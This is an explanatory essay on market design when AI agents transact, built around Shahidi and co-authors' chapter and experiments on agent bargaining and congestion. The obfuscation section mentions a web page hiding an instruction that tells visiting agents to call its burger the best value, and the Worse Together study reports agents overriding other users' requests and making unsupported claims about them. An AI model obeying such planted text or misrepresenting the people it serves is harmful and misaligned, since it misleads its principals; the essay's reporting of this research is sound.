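# Market design problems when AI agents transact, as set out by Shahidi and co-authors

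## The paper and its argument

An AI agent is software that perceives, reasons and acts in digital settings on someone else's behalf. Agents can already search online shops, compare offers and haggle, though imperfectly, and economists have begun to ask what happens to a market when many of its participants use them. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Peyman Shahidi, Gili Rusak, Benjamin Manning, Andrey Fradkin and John Horton argue that agents will make markets much easier to use, that this ease will bring harms of its own, and that the people who run markets will have to change the rules. Market design is the work of choosing these rules, which govern how participants meet, communicate, match and pay.

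The five authors, from MIT, Harvard and Boston University, wrote the paper for a workshop on transformative AI that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, held at Stanford in September 2025. Their draft is dated 16 September, and Horton presented it three days later. A revised text became NBER Working Paper 34468 and then chapter 6 of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a University of Chicago Press volume. The revision adds a disclosure that Fradkin worked at Amazon at the time and that the views are the authors' own. The disclosure matters because Amazon runs one of the marketplaces whose future the chapter considers, although the chapter openly discusses how platforms may steer their customers.

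The chapter is a conceptual essay with no formal model or new data. It relies on standard economic reasoning and other people's studies, and many of its claims are forecasts. Shahidi and colleagues call the net effect on welfare an empirical question. They also claim less than their title suggests. In their introduction to the book, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe the "Coasean Singularity" as a moment when transaction costs approach zero and the traditional boundaries of firms dissolve. Shahidi and colleagues never define the phrase. They expect transaction costs to fall a great deal and the line between what firms make and what they buy to shift, and they set superintelligence aside.

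### Transaction costs and the purchase of a grill

The title refers to Ronald Coase, who as a student in the early 1930s wondered why so many people work in firms, under managers who give orders, if prices coordinate production. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, answered that using prices is costly because someone has to discover them, negotiate, and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of those contracts with one, under which a worker agrees to follow directions within limits. The firm lasts only where this is cheaper than using the market. Coase (1991), in *The Institutional Structure of Production*, his Nobel lecture, added the costs of inspections and settling disputes. Economists now call all of these transaction costs. Coase also pointed out that an exchange does not take place when arranging it would cost more than it would yield.

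For someone buying a gas grill, transaction costs are mostly time. The slides for Horton's talk, which shares the paper's title, *The Coasean Singularity?*, break the consumer's side of a purchase into eight tasks (Horton, Shahidi and colleagues, 2025). Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to take over most of them, namely search, screening, quoting, negotiation and scheduling. The tasks left to the buyer come mainly at the start and end of the purchase.

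| Task | For a grill | What an agent can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Forming preferences | Deciding whether one wants a grill, and what for | It can ask questions and point out patterns; the wish remains the buyer's |
| Collecting information other than prices | Reading about size, burners and reliability | Nearly all of it |
| Drawing up a shortlist | Picking models worth a closer look | Nearly all of it |
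| Predicting which will please | Setting features against cooking habits | As much as its knowledge of the buyer allows |
| Comparing prices | Checking each seller, delivery included | Nearly all of it |
| Coming to terms | Settling price and warranty | Haggling, within limits the buyer sets |
| Executing the purchase | Paying and arranging delivery | The paperwork; the buyer still answers for the purchase |
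| Disputes and returns | Sending back a dented lid | Filing and chasing the claim |

The buyer in this example is the agent's principal, meaning the person, firm or platform the agent acts for. The shop may have an agent too. For each task, the principal gives an instruction, the agent tries, and the principal checks the result and either accepts it or starts again. The principal therefore saves the time the task used to take, minus the time spent instructing and checking. This is why Horton and colleagues expect the big gains to come when an agent does several tasks in a row without human approval in between.

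Longer chains also increase the potential losses. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, the published comment on the chapter, economist David Rothschild thinks the authors understate the difference between assisting and transacting. A buyer can judge a shortlist of grills against what they would have found alone, but an agent with authority to pay can commit its principal to a bad bargain, and misunderstanding what the principal wanted then costs money.

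Shahidi and co-authors expect agents to catch on first in markets that already support human agents or large matching platforms, such as property and job search, rather than in purchases like a grill. In these markets the stakes are high and one side often knows far more than the other. Rothschild finds this convincing for the near term, but suggests that the returns may later come from purchases worth less than a cent, which no human would bother to make. These are Coase's missing exchanges, which transaction costs had ruled out. The slides also include an exception for people who enjoy the errand itself, citing Kurt Vonnegut's essay on buying envelopes.

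### Whose agent it is

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents by who controls them. The user controls a bring-your-own agent and takes it from platform to platform; the paper's example is an agent built on Anthropic's models that shops at both Walmart and Amazon. A bowling-shoe agent comes from the platform where the transaction takes place, which lends it to the customer as a bowling alley lends shoes.

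A bring-your-own agent carries the user's preferences from one site to the next, can compare Walmart's grill with Amazon's, and need not tell either shop the most the user would pay. But the user has to set it up and pay for the subscription and computing, and may get worse service, because the platform has data and tools that an outside agent lacks and can slow or refuse its access. The platform's own bowling-shoe agent works immediately and well on that site, but it may favour the platform's products or never consider a grill on sale elsewhere.

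The platform faces a similar trade-off. If it supplies the agent, it can watch how customers shop, steer them, and make leaving harder, but it has to pay for the computing, takes on more liability, and may scare off customers who doubt that the agent serves their interests. If customers bring outside agents, those burdens shift to them, but the platform loses the insight into how they shop and the ability to lock them in. Horton and colleagues add that when the quality of these agents varies, shoppers with weaker ones may stay away for fear of being outclassed, as in high-frequency trading.

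Forecasts differ on whether platform-supplied or bring-your-own agents will win. The slides predict that fear of manipulation will push markets towards controlled environments with platform-supplied agents. Rothschild expects bring-your-own agents to prevail, though not in their present form. Many of today's agents click through web pages made for humans, an error-prone method that businesses resist; he expects future ones to deal directly with sellers' agents and software interfaces. His forecast seems to depend on platforms opening those interfaces, and he concedes that closed systems remain the norm because they feel safer to everyone involved. Shahidi, whom LaMontagne quotes in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, says that both outcomes are technically feasible, that firms and regulators will decide between them, and that the decision will be hard to reverse once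 defaults are in place. Some platforms have already moved to block outside agents.

### Good for each, worse for all

The chapter's central argument is that each person can be right to use an agent while everyone together ends up worse off. The main reason is externalities, which are harms or benefits that an action brings to people other than the person acting. An applicant whose agent writes the cover letters can send another application with almost no effort, but the employer still has to assess it. This gives a single applicant an edge, but when most applicants do it, employers receive more applications than they can usefully assess, a problem called congestion, and good matches become harder to find. Shahidi and colleagues also attribute problems to agents that serve their principals imperfectly and to parties who know different things. The slides add contests over a fixed prize, in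 which people pay for a better agent just to take a larger share from someone else.

Coase's later work bears on this, although the chapter does not discuss it. The economist Arthur Pigou had proposed what became the standard remedy for harmful externalities, a tax on whoever causes them. Coase replied that if transactions cost nothing, the parties would bargain their way to the arrangement that maximises wealth, whoever held the rights at the start, and the tax would be unnecessary. By that logic, a complete Coasean singularity would have no lasting congestion, because applicants' agents and employers' agents would agree on a price for the employer's attention. The problem that Shahidi and colleagues describe arises because transaction costs fall unevenly, so that applications become easy to send but remain laborious to assess, and no bargain over attention takes place. Coase thought that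 when transacting still costs something, theory could not settle whether bargaining or government action works better, and that one had to look at actual cases.

The other half of the argument is more hopeful. A procedure that looks efficient on paper may be wasteful once people's time is counted, and Shahidi and colleagues think that agents remove much of this burden. Their main example is a family of matching algorithms that require each participant to rank a great many options. Horton's slides give a sillier example, in which a shopper searches for toothpaste and the shopper's agent at once sends sellers a briefing on the shopper's tastes and dental history, a list of requirements and a formula for scoring offers, with bids due in ten milliseconds. An auction for a tube of toothpaste would take a person too much time, but an agent might run one at almost no cost.

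A third example concerns questions that are awkward to ask. A job applicant may want to know about maternity leave but not ask, because the employer could infer something from the question. If both sides commit their agents in advance to ask every lawful question and pass on only the relevant answers, asking reveals nothing. This works only if applicants commit whether or not they care about leave. If only those who care committed, the employer could draw the same inference from their decision to commit.

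So the same fall in costs produces both the flood and the new remedies, and the authors do not estimate which effect is larger.

### Cheaper search and the survival of price differences

The authors are most cautious about prices, because economists have been wrong about them before. Many economists expected the internet to end price dispersion, the sale of the same product at different prices by different sellers. They reasoned that if shoppers could compare every price at no cost, sellers of identical goods would have to undercut one another until little profit remained. Coase had been more guarded in 1937. He thought that specialists might sell information about prices, and that they would reduce the cost of discovering prices but not eliminate it. Early evidence supported him. Ellison and Ellison (2024), in *Match Quality, Search, and the Internet Market for Used Books*, cite one study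 in which books and CDs were 9 to 16 per cent cheaper online but their prices were more dispersed than in shops, and another that found an average gap of over $100 between the highest and lowest online prices for consumer electronics.

The authors have wavered on whether agents will reduce price dispersion where search engines failed to. The September draft calls it an open question. In the slides, they say that tireless comparison shopping might drive dispersion down, then warn later that it might not. In the final chapter, they say the outcome is unclear and add that agents could make dispersion worse. They also offer three explanations for why the internet failed to reduce it, and agents affect each one differently.

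One explanation is the rising value of human time. As people become more productive, they give up more earnings or leisure for each hour they spend hunting for a bargain, and this increase may have outpaced improvements in search tools. Economists call the general pattern Baumol's cost disease. If this is the cause, agents nearly remove it, because they search using computing rather than human hours, and people need time only to instruct them and check their work. But the explanation has little support. It is "one conjecture" in the slides, is absent from the draft, and appears in the chapter with a "perhaps" and no evidence.

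Differences between products are a better-documented cause, and agents would not remove it. Ellison and Ellison tell of an out-of-print academic book that one of them bought online for about $20. Inside the cover was a half-erased pencilled price of $0.75, at which nobody passing the shelf had wanted it. Their model has a seller with a single copy who waits for the right buyer. Shoppers arrive at rate γ, a share D(p) of them would pay the price p, and the seller discounts future income at rate r, so that the expected profit is

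π(p) = γpD(p) / (r + γD(p)).

Better search raises γ, and the most profitable price then rises or stays the same. In the version where each 1 per cent rise in price loses 2 per cent of buyers, quadrupling the number of visitors doubles the most profitable price. Prices also spread out, because well-known sellers can wait for a keen buyer while obscure ones have to compete for bargain hunters.

High, scattered prices can be a sign that such a market is working. Ellison and Ellison estimate that the move online more than doubled the welfare produced by the used-book trade, with booksellers and buyers sharing the gain about equally. Shahidi and colleagues note that agents that know their principals' tastes could increase such gains. But the result depends on limited supply and on some buyers valuing the item far more than others do. It may carry over to spare rooms and freelancers, as Ellison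 and Ellison suggest, but it applies less well to mass-produced goods such as grills.

The remaining explanation is obfuscation, sellers' deliberate effort to make comparison hard. In *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, Ellison and Ellison (2009) studied small retailers of computer memory who found most of their customers through Pricewatch, a price search engine. For the cheapest modules, a 1 per cent rise in price reduced sales at the retailer that supplied their data by some 20 per cent or more. Simple pricing theory would then predict margins of 3 to 6 per cent. The retailer's markup across its memory modules averaged about 12 per cent, and Ellison and Ellison attribute the difference to obfuscation. Some sellers had listed a module at $1 and charged $40 for shipping. Others advertised a poor product at a low price, with no warranty and a fee for returns, and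 then persuaded visitors to upgrade.

Agents should weaken both of these devices. They can read the small print with little effort, and in the Ellisons' model sellers can charge a high price for an upgrade only because shoppers need time to check a rival's price. Sellers still have a motive to obfuscate, though, and can try to mislead the agent instead. Horton and colleagues imagine a shop that shows software one price and charges another at checkout, and a web page with a hidden instruction telling any visiting agent to report that its burger is the best value in town. They also expect offers that bundle unrelated goods to confuse the agent. The history of Pricewatch suggests that such contests last a while. Pricewatch first capped shipping fees for memory modules at $11. Some retailers then left the shipping column blank, and one warned that standard orders might take two weeks to arrive.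 Pricewatch later required sellers to list shipping charges and ranked them by the full price.

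## Flooding, and the fees, caps and signals against it

Pricewatch dealt with hidden shipping charges by changing its listing rules. Shahidi and colleagues expect congestion to force many platforms to change their rules too, because agents can post, message, bid and apply with almost no effort. They predict fees and other limits that make these actions harder again. Most of the evidence on whether such limits would work comes from online job markets.

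### The cost of one more application

As an invented example, suppose a job is worth $1,000 to the worker who gets it, and reading each application costs the employer $3 in time. Applying makes sense when the chance of success times $1,000 exceeds the cost of applying. If an application takes $20 worth of effort, people apply when their chance exceeds 2 per cent. If an agent cuts that cost to $0.10, they apply when it exceeds 0.01 per cent. Applicants have no reason to consider the employer's $3. A Pigouvian fee of $3 per application would make them take it into account, raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.31 per cent.

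These thresholds can be converted into numbers of applicants by assuming that everyone has the same chance of being hired, that people keep applying until it is no longer worthwhile, and that the employer reads every application and hires one person. The last row adds a much higher fee for comparison.

| Cost to each applicant | Lowest chance worth taking | Applicants | Their total effort | Employer's reading | Fees paid |
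|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 of effort | 2% | 50 | $1,000 | $150 | None |
| $0.10 of effort | 0.01% | 10,000 | $1,000 | $30,000 | None |
| $0.10 of effort and a $3 fee | 0.31% | 322 | $32 | $966 | $966 |
| $0.10 of effort and a $19.90 fee | 2% | 50 | $5 | $150 | $995 |

In practice, no employer would read 10,000 applications. It would stop early and miss good candidates.

The $3 fee does not account for two other effects. Applicants displace one another, so much of an additional applicant's expected gain comes from reducing the other applicants' chances, which is a reason for a higher fee. But real applicants differ, and an additional one may turn out to be the best, which benefits the employer as well and is a reason for a lower fee. Horton, Vasserman and Watt (2024), in *Reducing congestion in labor markets*, conclude that a job can attract the wrong number of applications because jobseekers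 consider neither the full costs nor the full benefits of applying.

### More applications and more job posts

Job application numbers were rising long before people had AI agents. *Job Search Technology, Selection, and Hiring* (Bagga and Mann, 2026) compares surveys of unemployed Americans who were applying for jobs. In 1979–80, virtually none of them sent more than ten applications in four weeks; in 2021–22, almost 20 per cent sent more than 20. More recently, applications on LinkedIn rose 45 per cent in a year, according to a June 2025 *New York Times* article cited in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025). That figure alone doesn't show how much of the rise came from generative AI, which many people blame, and how much came from other causes, such as more people looking for work.

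Employers seem to have responded by screening harder. Bagga and Mann show that recruitment specialists rose from 4 per cent of US employment in business and financial operations in 1998 to nearly 9 per cent in 2024. Vacancy-filling rates also fell most in the sectors that advertise most heavily online. This is a correlation across sectors, but it fits their model, in which easier applications make firms choosier and slower to hire.

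Shahidi and colleagues cite the same *New York Times* article and a field experiment, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025), for their claim that AI may flood employers with applications. The experiment is an odd source for that claim because it tested AI help with writing job posts, not applications. *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), an earlier draft, describes the design. In June and July 2023, a large online labour market randomly divided 181,962 newly registered employers into two groups. One group wrote job posts as usual. The other could type a sentence or two and have a language model draft the post, and about three-quarters took up the offer.

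Employers who were offered AI-drafted job posts were 19 per cent more likely to post a job and spent 44 per cent less time writing, but the number of matches did not rise. The additional posts came from employers who were less intent on hiring, and the AI-drafted text was more generic. Jobseekers sent these employers 106,565 more applications than they sent the others, but no more hires resulted. Wiles and Horton estimated that the resulting welfare loss per post was six times the value of the time employers saved.

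AI produced a flood of applications in this experiment, mainly because there were more posts, though each post in the AI group also drew about 5 per cent more applications. The experiment is good evidence for the general mechanism of congestion, but weak evidence of how many more applications people send when an agent writes them. The effect on posting may also be smaller elsewhere. Only about a quarter of first-time employers on this platform normally finish a post they have started, against 92 per cent of experienced ones, so drafting help could add unusually many posts.

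### When writing stops being a signal

The volume of messages would matter less if recipients could still pick out the serious ones. They used to rely partly on costly signals, which convey information because they take more effort or money than some senders can spend. As Wiles explains in MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, applicants took a long, detailed post to mean that the employer was serious, and before AI a long post took more time to write. The AI-drafted posts were all about the same length, and those that employers had spent the least time on attracted more applicants.

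The best evidence on applicants' signals comes from Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely each proposal for a coding job was tailored to the post. Before language models were widely used, increasing tailoring by one standard deviation raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Afterwards, employers would pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

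Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on hiring by fitting a model to the earlier data and simulating the same market without written signals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19 per cent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Total surplus, the combined gain to workers and employers, fell by only 1 per cent, partly because workers no longer spent time writing and the less able workers who won the jobs tended to have lower costs. Employers got less able workers but paid 5 per cent lower wages, and came out slightly ahead. Most of the harm in the simulation therefore comes from abler workers losing jobs to less able ones. The simulation assumes that nothing replaces the lost signal.

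Employers did look for replacement signals. Cui and colleagues studied the same platform after it introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals in April 2023. They found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51 per cent, while the correlation between callbacks and workers' review scores rose by 5 per cent. They found no change in overall hiring. Relying on reviews favours established workers over newcomers, and reviews may not be a good guide to ability. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics employers can observe, including reputation on the platform, explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability.

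An experiment on résumés seems to show the opposite. In *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) studied nearly half a million jobseekers, some of whom received algorithmic help with their writing. The help raised their probability of being hired by 8 per cent, and the researchers found no evidence that employers were less satisfied. They explain the result by saying that good writing makes ability easier to see, rather than proving it.

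The two findings are compatible. The résumé tool mostly corrected spelling and grammar, while the tool on Freelancer.com wrote the whole proposal. Before that tool, a tailored proposal was informative because it took effort to write. The 8 per cent gain also reflects the advantage of having help that others lack, so some of it may have come at the expense of other applicants, and it could shrink if everyone had the tool.

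### Fees for posts, drafts and page requests

Shahidi and colleagues suggest that social media platforms might charge for each post, but do not propose a price. Wiles suggests that employers pay 10 cents or a dollar to use AI when they create a job post. In Wiles and Horton's experiment, the AI tool saved employers about three and a half minutes per post, so a dollar would roughly cancel the saving for someone whose time is worth $17 an hour, and 10 cents would offset about a tenth of it. Wiles and Horton did not test a charge. Employers could avoid a charge for using AI by drafting the post in an outside chatbot and pasting it in. A charge on every post would be harder to avoid, though it would not make the posts less generic.

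The chapter's example of a Pigouvian fee already in use is pay-per-crawl, which Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, introduced as a private beta in July 2025. A site owner could admit an AI company's crawler (the software that fetches pages) for free, block it, or charge a flat price per request. Shahidi and colleagues read this as making agents pay for the traffic costs they impose on websites.

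This reading fits less well now that Cloudflare has moved on to other ways of charging. Cloudflare's *Making AI search smarter* calls crawling "a crude measure of value", because an AI company may fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. The company's newer scheme, Pay Per Use, pays publishers for the uses that AI companies report (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*). Its Monetization Gateway lets a site charge any caller for any resource, including data and software tools. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, by Lohe, Ridgely and Papper, presents it as the next step after pay-per-crawl. The gateway went into closed beta on 30 September 2026 for eligible US buyers and sellers, with payment in a digital currency pegged to the dollar (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Cloudflare just announced a tool that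 lets businesses charge AI agents*). Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) lists the company's own AI Gateway among the first sellers.

A Pigouvian fee is based on the burden a visit creates, whereas a charge per use is based on what the visitor gets out of it, which makes it more like a royalty. Even under pay-per-crawl, owners could set any price, regardless of what it cost to serve a page. All these charges depend on the power to refuse a request, which Cloudflare has been using more. Constantin (2026), in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*, reported the company's plan to block AI training bots from ad-supported pages by default from 15 September.

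Another recent arrangement looks more like Coase's bargaining than Pigou's tax. Cloudflare's chief executive says that OpenAI pays for hints about when pages change, and that sites may charge less to agents that explain their visits (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*). The hints let a crawler skip unchanged pages, which saves both sides money.

### Caps, scarce signals and applicant counts

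The evidence for caps is better than the evidence for fees. In a field experiment in an online labour market, Horton and colleagues put a soft cap on the number of applicants for some jobs. Employers who wanted more applicants could lift the cap with one click. The cap saved jobseekers effort and reduced applicants by 11 per cent, with no discernible effect on the probability of a hire or the quality of the match.

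The result may not hold in a market full of agents. A cap that admits whoever applies first rewards speed, and agents can apply within seconds of a job appearing. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers on Freelancer.com already receive around 60 applications within a few minutes.

Freelancer.com limits how many bids workers can send instead. Cui and colleagues describe its plans, which allowed 6 bids a month for free, 50 for $4.99 and 100 for $8.95. The paid plans cost roughly 10 cents a bid, about the cost that deters almost nobody in the illustration. Because the platform earns money from bids, it has little reason to reduce their number. Only the $8.95 plan and those above it included the AI writing tool, so the workers who could send the most bids could also write them fastest.

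A market can also limit signals of interest while leaving applications unlimited. When applying is free, applicants can tell every employer that it is their first choice, so employers have no reason to believe them. *Optimal Signaling Mechanisms for One-round Matching Markets* (2026) analyses markets that give applicants a few official signals to send with their applications. The application service for US medical residencies has begun using gold and silver signals in a few specialties. The signals are free, but an applicant who uses one on a hospital cannot use it on another, which makes them credible. They would lose that credibility if one person could get more signals by opening false accounts.

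Platforms can also show people how crowded each job is. *Competition avoidance vs. herding in job search* (Fradkin, Bhole and Horton, 2026) reports three experiments on a large job board. Showing the number of previous applicants steered people towards jobs with few applicants, but it also increased the total number of applications. Showing the count can therefore spread applications more evenly, which helps employers who receive too few, but it does not reduce the total amount employers have to read.

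### A simulated flood

None of these experiments tested a market in which everyone has an agent. Rohit Krishnan and a co-author simulated one in *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, an essay on Krishnan's blog, Strange Loop Canon. In the simulation, customers look for contractors. Each customer has hidden weights on six attributes, and a match forms when it is good enough for both sides. At full adoption, contractors receive five times as many requests, the response rate falls from 48 to 2 per cent, and net welfare drops by 88 per cent. Adding prices, which let agents express how much they want a match, removes most of the loss.

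The size of the collapse depends on how the simulated contractors behave. If they had kept sending the same number of replies, five times as many requests would have cut the response rate to about 10 per cent. A fall to 2 per cent means they sent only about a fifth as many replies as before. Overwhelmed contractors might do that, but real ones might also keep answering as many messages as they can handle. The remedy also differs from a charge per message, because prices in the simulation convey information about preferences, so fewer customers and contractors need to contact each other. The result supports the idea that a market full of agents needs prices, but it is not field evidence and does not show that an application fee would work.

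### What a fee can and cannot do

The best argument for a fee is that it transfers money to someone else, while effort is used up. In the first row of the table, 50 applicants spend $1,000 worth of effort on one job, and much of that effort is duplicated. The $19.90 fee also limits the number to 50 and costs applicants the same in total, but $995 of that goes to someone else. The time and effort used, including the employer's reading, falls from $1,150 to $155. The $3 fee saves much less because it covers the cost of reading but does not account for displacement. With that fee, 322 people apply, and the time and effort used still total about $1,000.

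The comparison makes the fee look better than it is, because some of the old effort gave employers information. On Freelancer.com, able workers could write a well-tailored proposal with less effort than others, so employers could learn something about a worker's ability from it. A fee costs everyone the same. It discourages people who have little interest in the job or doubt they will get it, but it does not show the employer which of the remaining applicants can do the work.

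A fee also weighs more on the poor. At $3 each, 20 applications in four weeks cost $60, which is a much more serious expense for someone who has been out of work for months than for someone with savings. The fee will deter some good candidates who are short of cash. Rationed signals avoid this problem because everyone gets the same number.

Who receives the fees also matters. If employers keep them, some will advertise fake jobs to collect them. If the platform keeps them, it profits from the flood. Making entry more expensive is also not always an improvement. Wiles and Horton cite a 2023 study by Filippas and colleagues, which found that when an online labour market subsidised entry, workers' financial gains outweighed the cost of the additional job search.

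The right fee would also fall as employers adopt agents of their own. If software can assess an application for a cent instead of $3, each applicant imposes almost no cost on the employer, and most of the case for a Pigouvian fee disappears. Cheaper assessment does not restore the lost signal, however, because when every proposal is equally well tailored, the employer has to find evidence of ability elsewhere.

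## Bargaining between agents, and matching by algorithm

Fees and caps affect how many people approach each other, but those who make contact still have to agree on terms, and using agents changes how that bargaining happens. Bargaining theory usually assumes that people want to finish quickly because their time is scarce. Shahidi and colleagues point out that agents are limited by computing power instead, so they can start negotiating earlier, hold many negotiations at once and persist for longer. Their example is an agent that begins haggling in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027.

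### Fast agents and impatient principals

An agent's time may cost almost nothing even when its principal is in a hurry. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining shows how much impatience matters. Two parties have a gain to divide, such as the $100 by which a buyer values a grill more than the seller does. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts or waits a round and makes a counter-offer. This can continue indefinitely. Both parties lose by waiting because a dollar next round is worth only δ₁ dollars now to party 1 and δ₂ to party 2, both less than 1.

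Whoever proposes has to offer the other party as much as it could get by waiting a round and proposing in its turn. If x is the share that party 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share that party 2 keeps when it proposes, then

1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x, so that x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

Suppose party 1 discounts the future at r₁ = 10 per cent a year and party 2 at r₂ = 20 per cent. If each round takes a year, party 1 gets about 70 per cent of the gain when it proposes first and about 63 per cent when party 2 does. As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first disappears, and party 1's share approaches r₂ / (r₁ + r₂), or two thirds. Party 1, which is more patient, still gets twice as much as party 2 even if their agents exchange offers in milliseconds.

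MIT IDE's *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* describes a fresh-produce trade in which human brokers make one call at a time and deals take days, while the goods move closer to spoiling. AI agents that reached a deal in minutes would save those days, which could benefit both sides. A grower with ripe strawberries would still be in a weaker bargaining position than a buyer who can wait.

The other two advantages that Shahidi and co-authors mention could help an impatient principal more than speed does. Someone who starts looking 18 months ahead loses little by waiting another week. Either side's agent can also negotiate with several parties in parallel to find a better alternative, but in a standard extension of Rubinstein's model, an alternative helps only if it beats what the party would have got anyway. Party 2 expects about $33 of the $100, so an outside offer worth $25 would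 not change its share, but one worth $40 would let it insist on $40.

Rubinstein also analysed a version in which each round costs each party a fixed amount. The party with the lower cost then takes all or nearly all of the gain, however small the difference in costs. A person haggling with an agent is roughly in the position of the higher-cost party, and the slides for Horton's talk include the advice "Never haggle with a robot". In the slides, Shahidi and colleagues predict that people will refuse to negotiate or share information when the other side bears no cost, and will ask for a human because a human's time is expensive.

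The slides' main example is less convincing. They predict that candidates will dislike AI job interviews because a firm could interview thousands of people at no cost to itself. But in a large field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel (2025), which the final chapter cites, 78 per cent of applicants given the choice picked the AI interviewer over a human one. The prediction may still hold for haggling, which, unlike an interview, sets a price.

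### Trades that fail because of private information

The parties in Rubinstein's model know how much there is to divide. In most real negotiations, only the seller knows the lowest price they would accept and only the buyer knows the most they would pay, so each can gain by bluffing. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when neither side can be sure a worthwhile trade exists, no procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile trade takes place, unless it forces someone to take part or an outsider pays a subsidy.

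For example, suppose the buyer's and the seller's figures are each equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. Under the best possible procedure, they trade only when the buyer's figure is at least $25 higher than the seller's. About 44 per cent of worthwhile trades then fail. These are the least valuable ones, so the loss is about 16 per cent of the possible gains.

This loss comes from the incentive to bluff, which agents inherit from their principals, so free haggling cannot recover it. Shahidi and colleagues expect consumers' agents to withhold information to get better prices. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, reviews trading rules from floor trading to AI agents and concludes: "Impossibility results persist; only their cost moves." Agents could still reduce the loss by bringing more people together. In an auction with many buyers and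 sellers, one person's bluff hardly affects the price, and the loss shrinks quickly as more people join.

### Experiments with bargaining agents

The best field evidence comes from two experiments that the AI company Anthropic ran on its own staff with its own models. In *Project Deal* (2026), the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Agents then traded for them, with no human intervention, in four parallel versions of the same marketplace. Employees exchanged the actual goods in only one version, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

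In two of the versions, each person's agent ran on a randomly assigned model, either the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers with the stronger model earned $2.68 more, and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker. People did not seem to notice the difference, and rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker model's, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or the likelihood of a sale.

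The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), tested how well agents represent people. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor. Each participant also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking matched theirs on 61 per cent of pairs, or about 27 of 45, where guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it is weak grounds for letting an agent spend someone's money. The agents traded well given what they knew, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented.

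The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in the earlier experiment, the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Zhu and colleagues (2025) had already found in *The Automated but Risky Game* that some models win much better terms than others in simulated consumer deals, and that some overspend or accept unreasonable offers. Rubinstein's model assumes that both parties bargain perfectly, so it doesn't allow for such differences. At present, how the gain is divided seems to depend on the agent's skill as well as the principal's patience, and people may not know when they have the weaker agent.

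Agents can deal with many parties at once, but none of this shows that they do, and one large simulation suggests that they may not. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either restaurants or contractors, with an AI agent for each. A customer benefited only if the purchase included everything requested. When the researchers gave the customers' agents the three best-matching businesses, the best models came close to the highest possible welfare.

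The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the list of results was longer. Going from three results to 100 reduced customers' welfare by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. They accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and rarely accepted the third.

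Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents' habit of taking the first offer helps explain the fall in welfare, because longer lists make it more likely that an early offer comes from an unsuitable business. The habit does little harm when the offers are similar. If agents buy from whoever answers first, businesses gain more from replying quickly than from improving their offers. The simulation used invented data, and its models date from 2025, so the size of the bias may have changed since.

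Newer models still have trouble when each serves a different person. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models everyday tasks in which simulated users shared something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents stalled as teams grew, and others overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about them. These tasks required coordination rather than haggling over a price, but they posed the same difficulty of reconciling what several users want.

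### Rules for negotiation

Better rules might correct some of these failures even if the agents stay the same. In the workshop slides, Shahidi and colleagues list three rules that agents would make practical: fixed windows, no exploding offers and programmable holds. A fixed window is a set period for negotiating. An exploding offer expires before the recipient has time to compare it with others. A programmable hold would reserve an item temporarily, on conditions software can check, such as holding a flat until the tenant's loan is approved.

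Fixed windows are the most direct remedy for the rush to accept the first proposal. If an agent may not accept anything until the window closes, a business gains nothing by replying a second before its rivals. Some economists have proposed batch auctions as a similar remedy for races between high-speed traders on stock exchanges. These auctions would collect orders over a short interval and process them together. Aldridge lists delayed price discovery as the drawback of batching. In bargaining, a deadline also gives power to whoever makes the last offer, since the other side must take it or get nothing. A fixed window would therefore need a further rule, such as sealed final offers from both sides.

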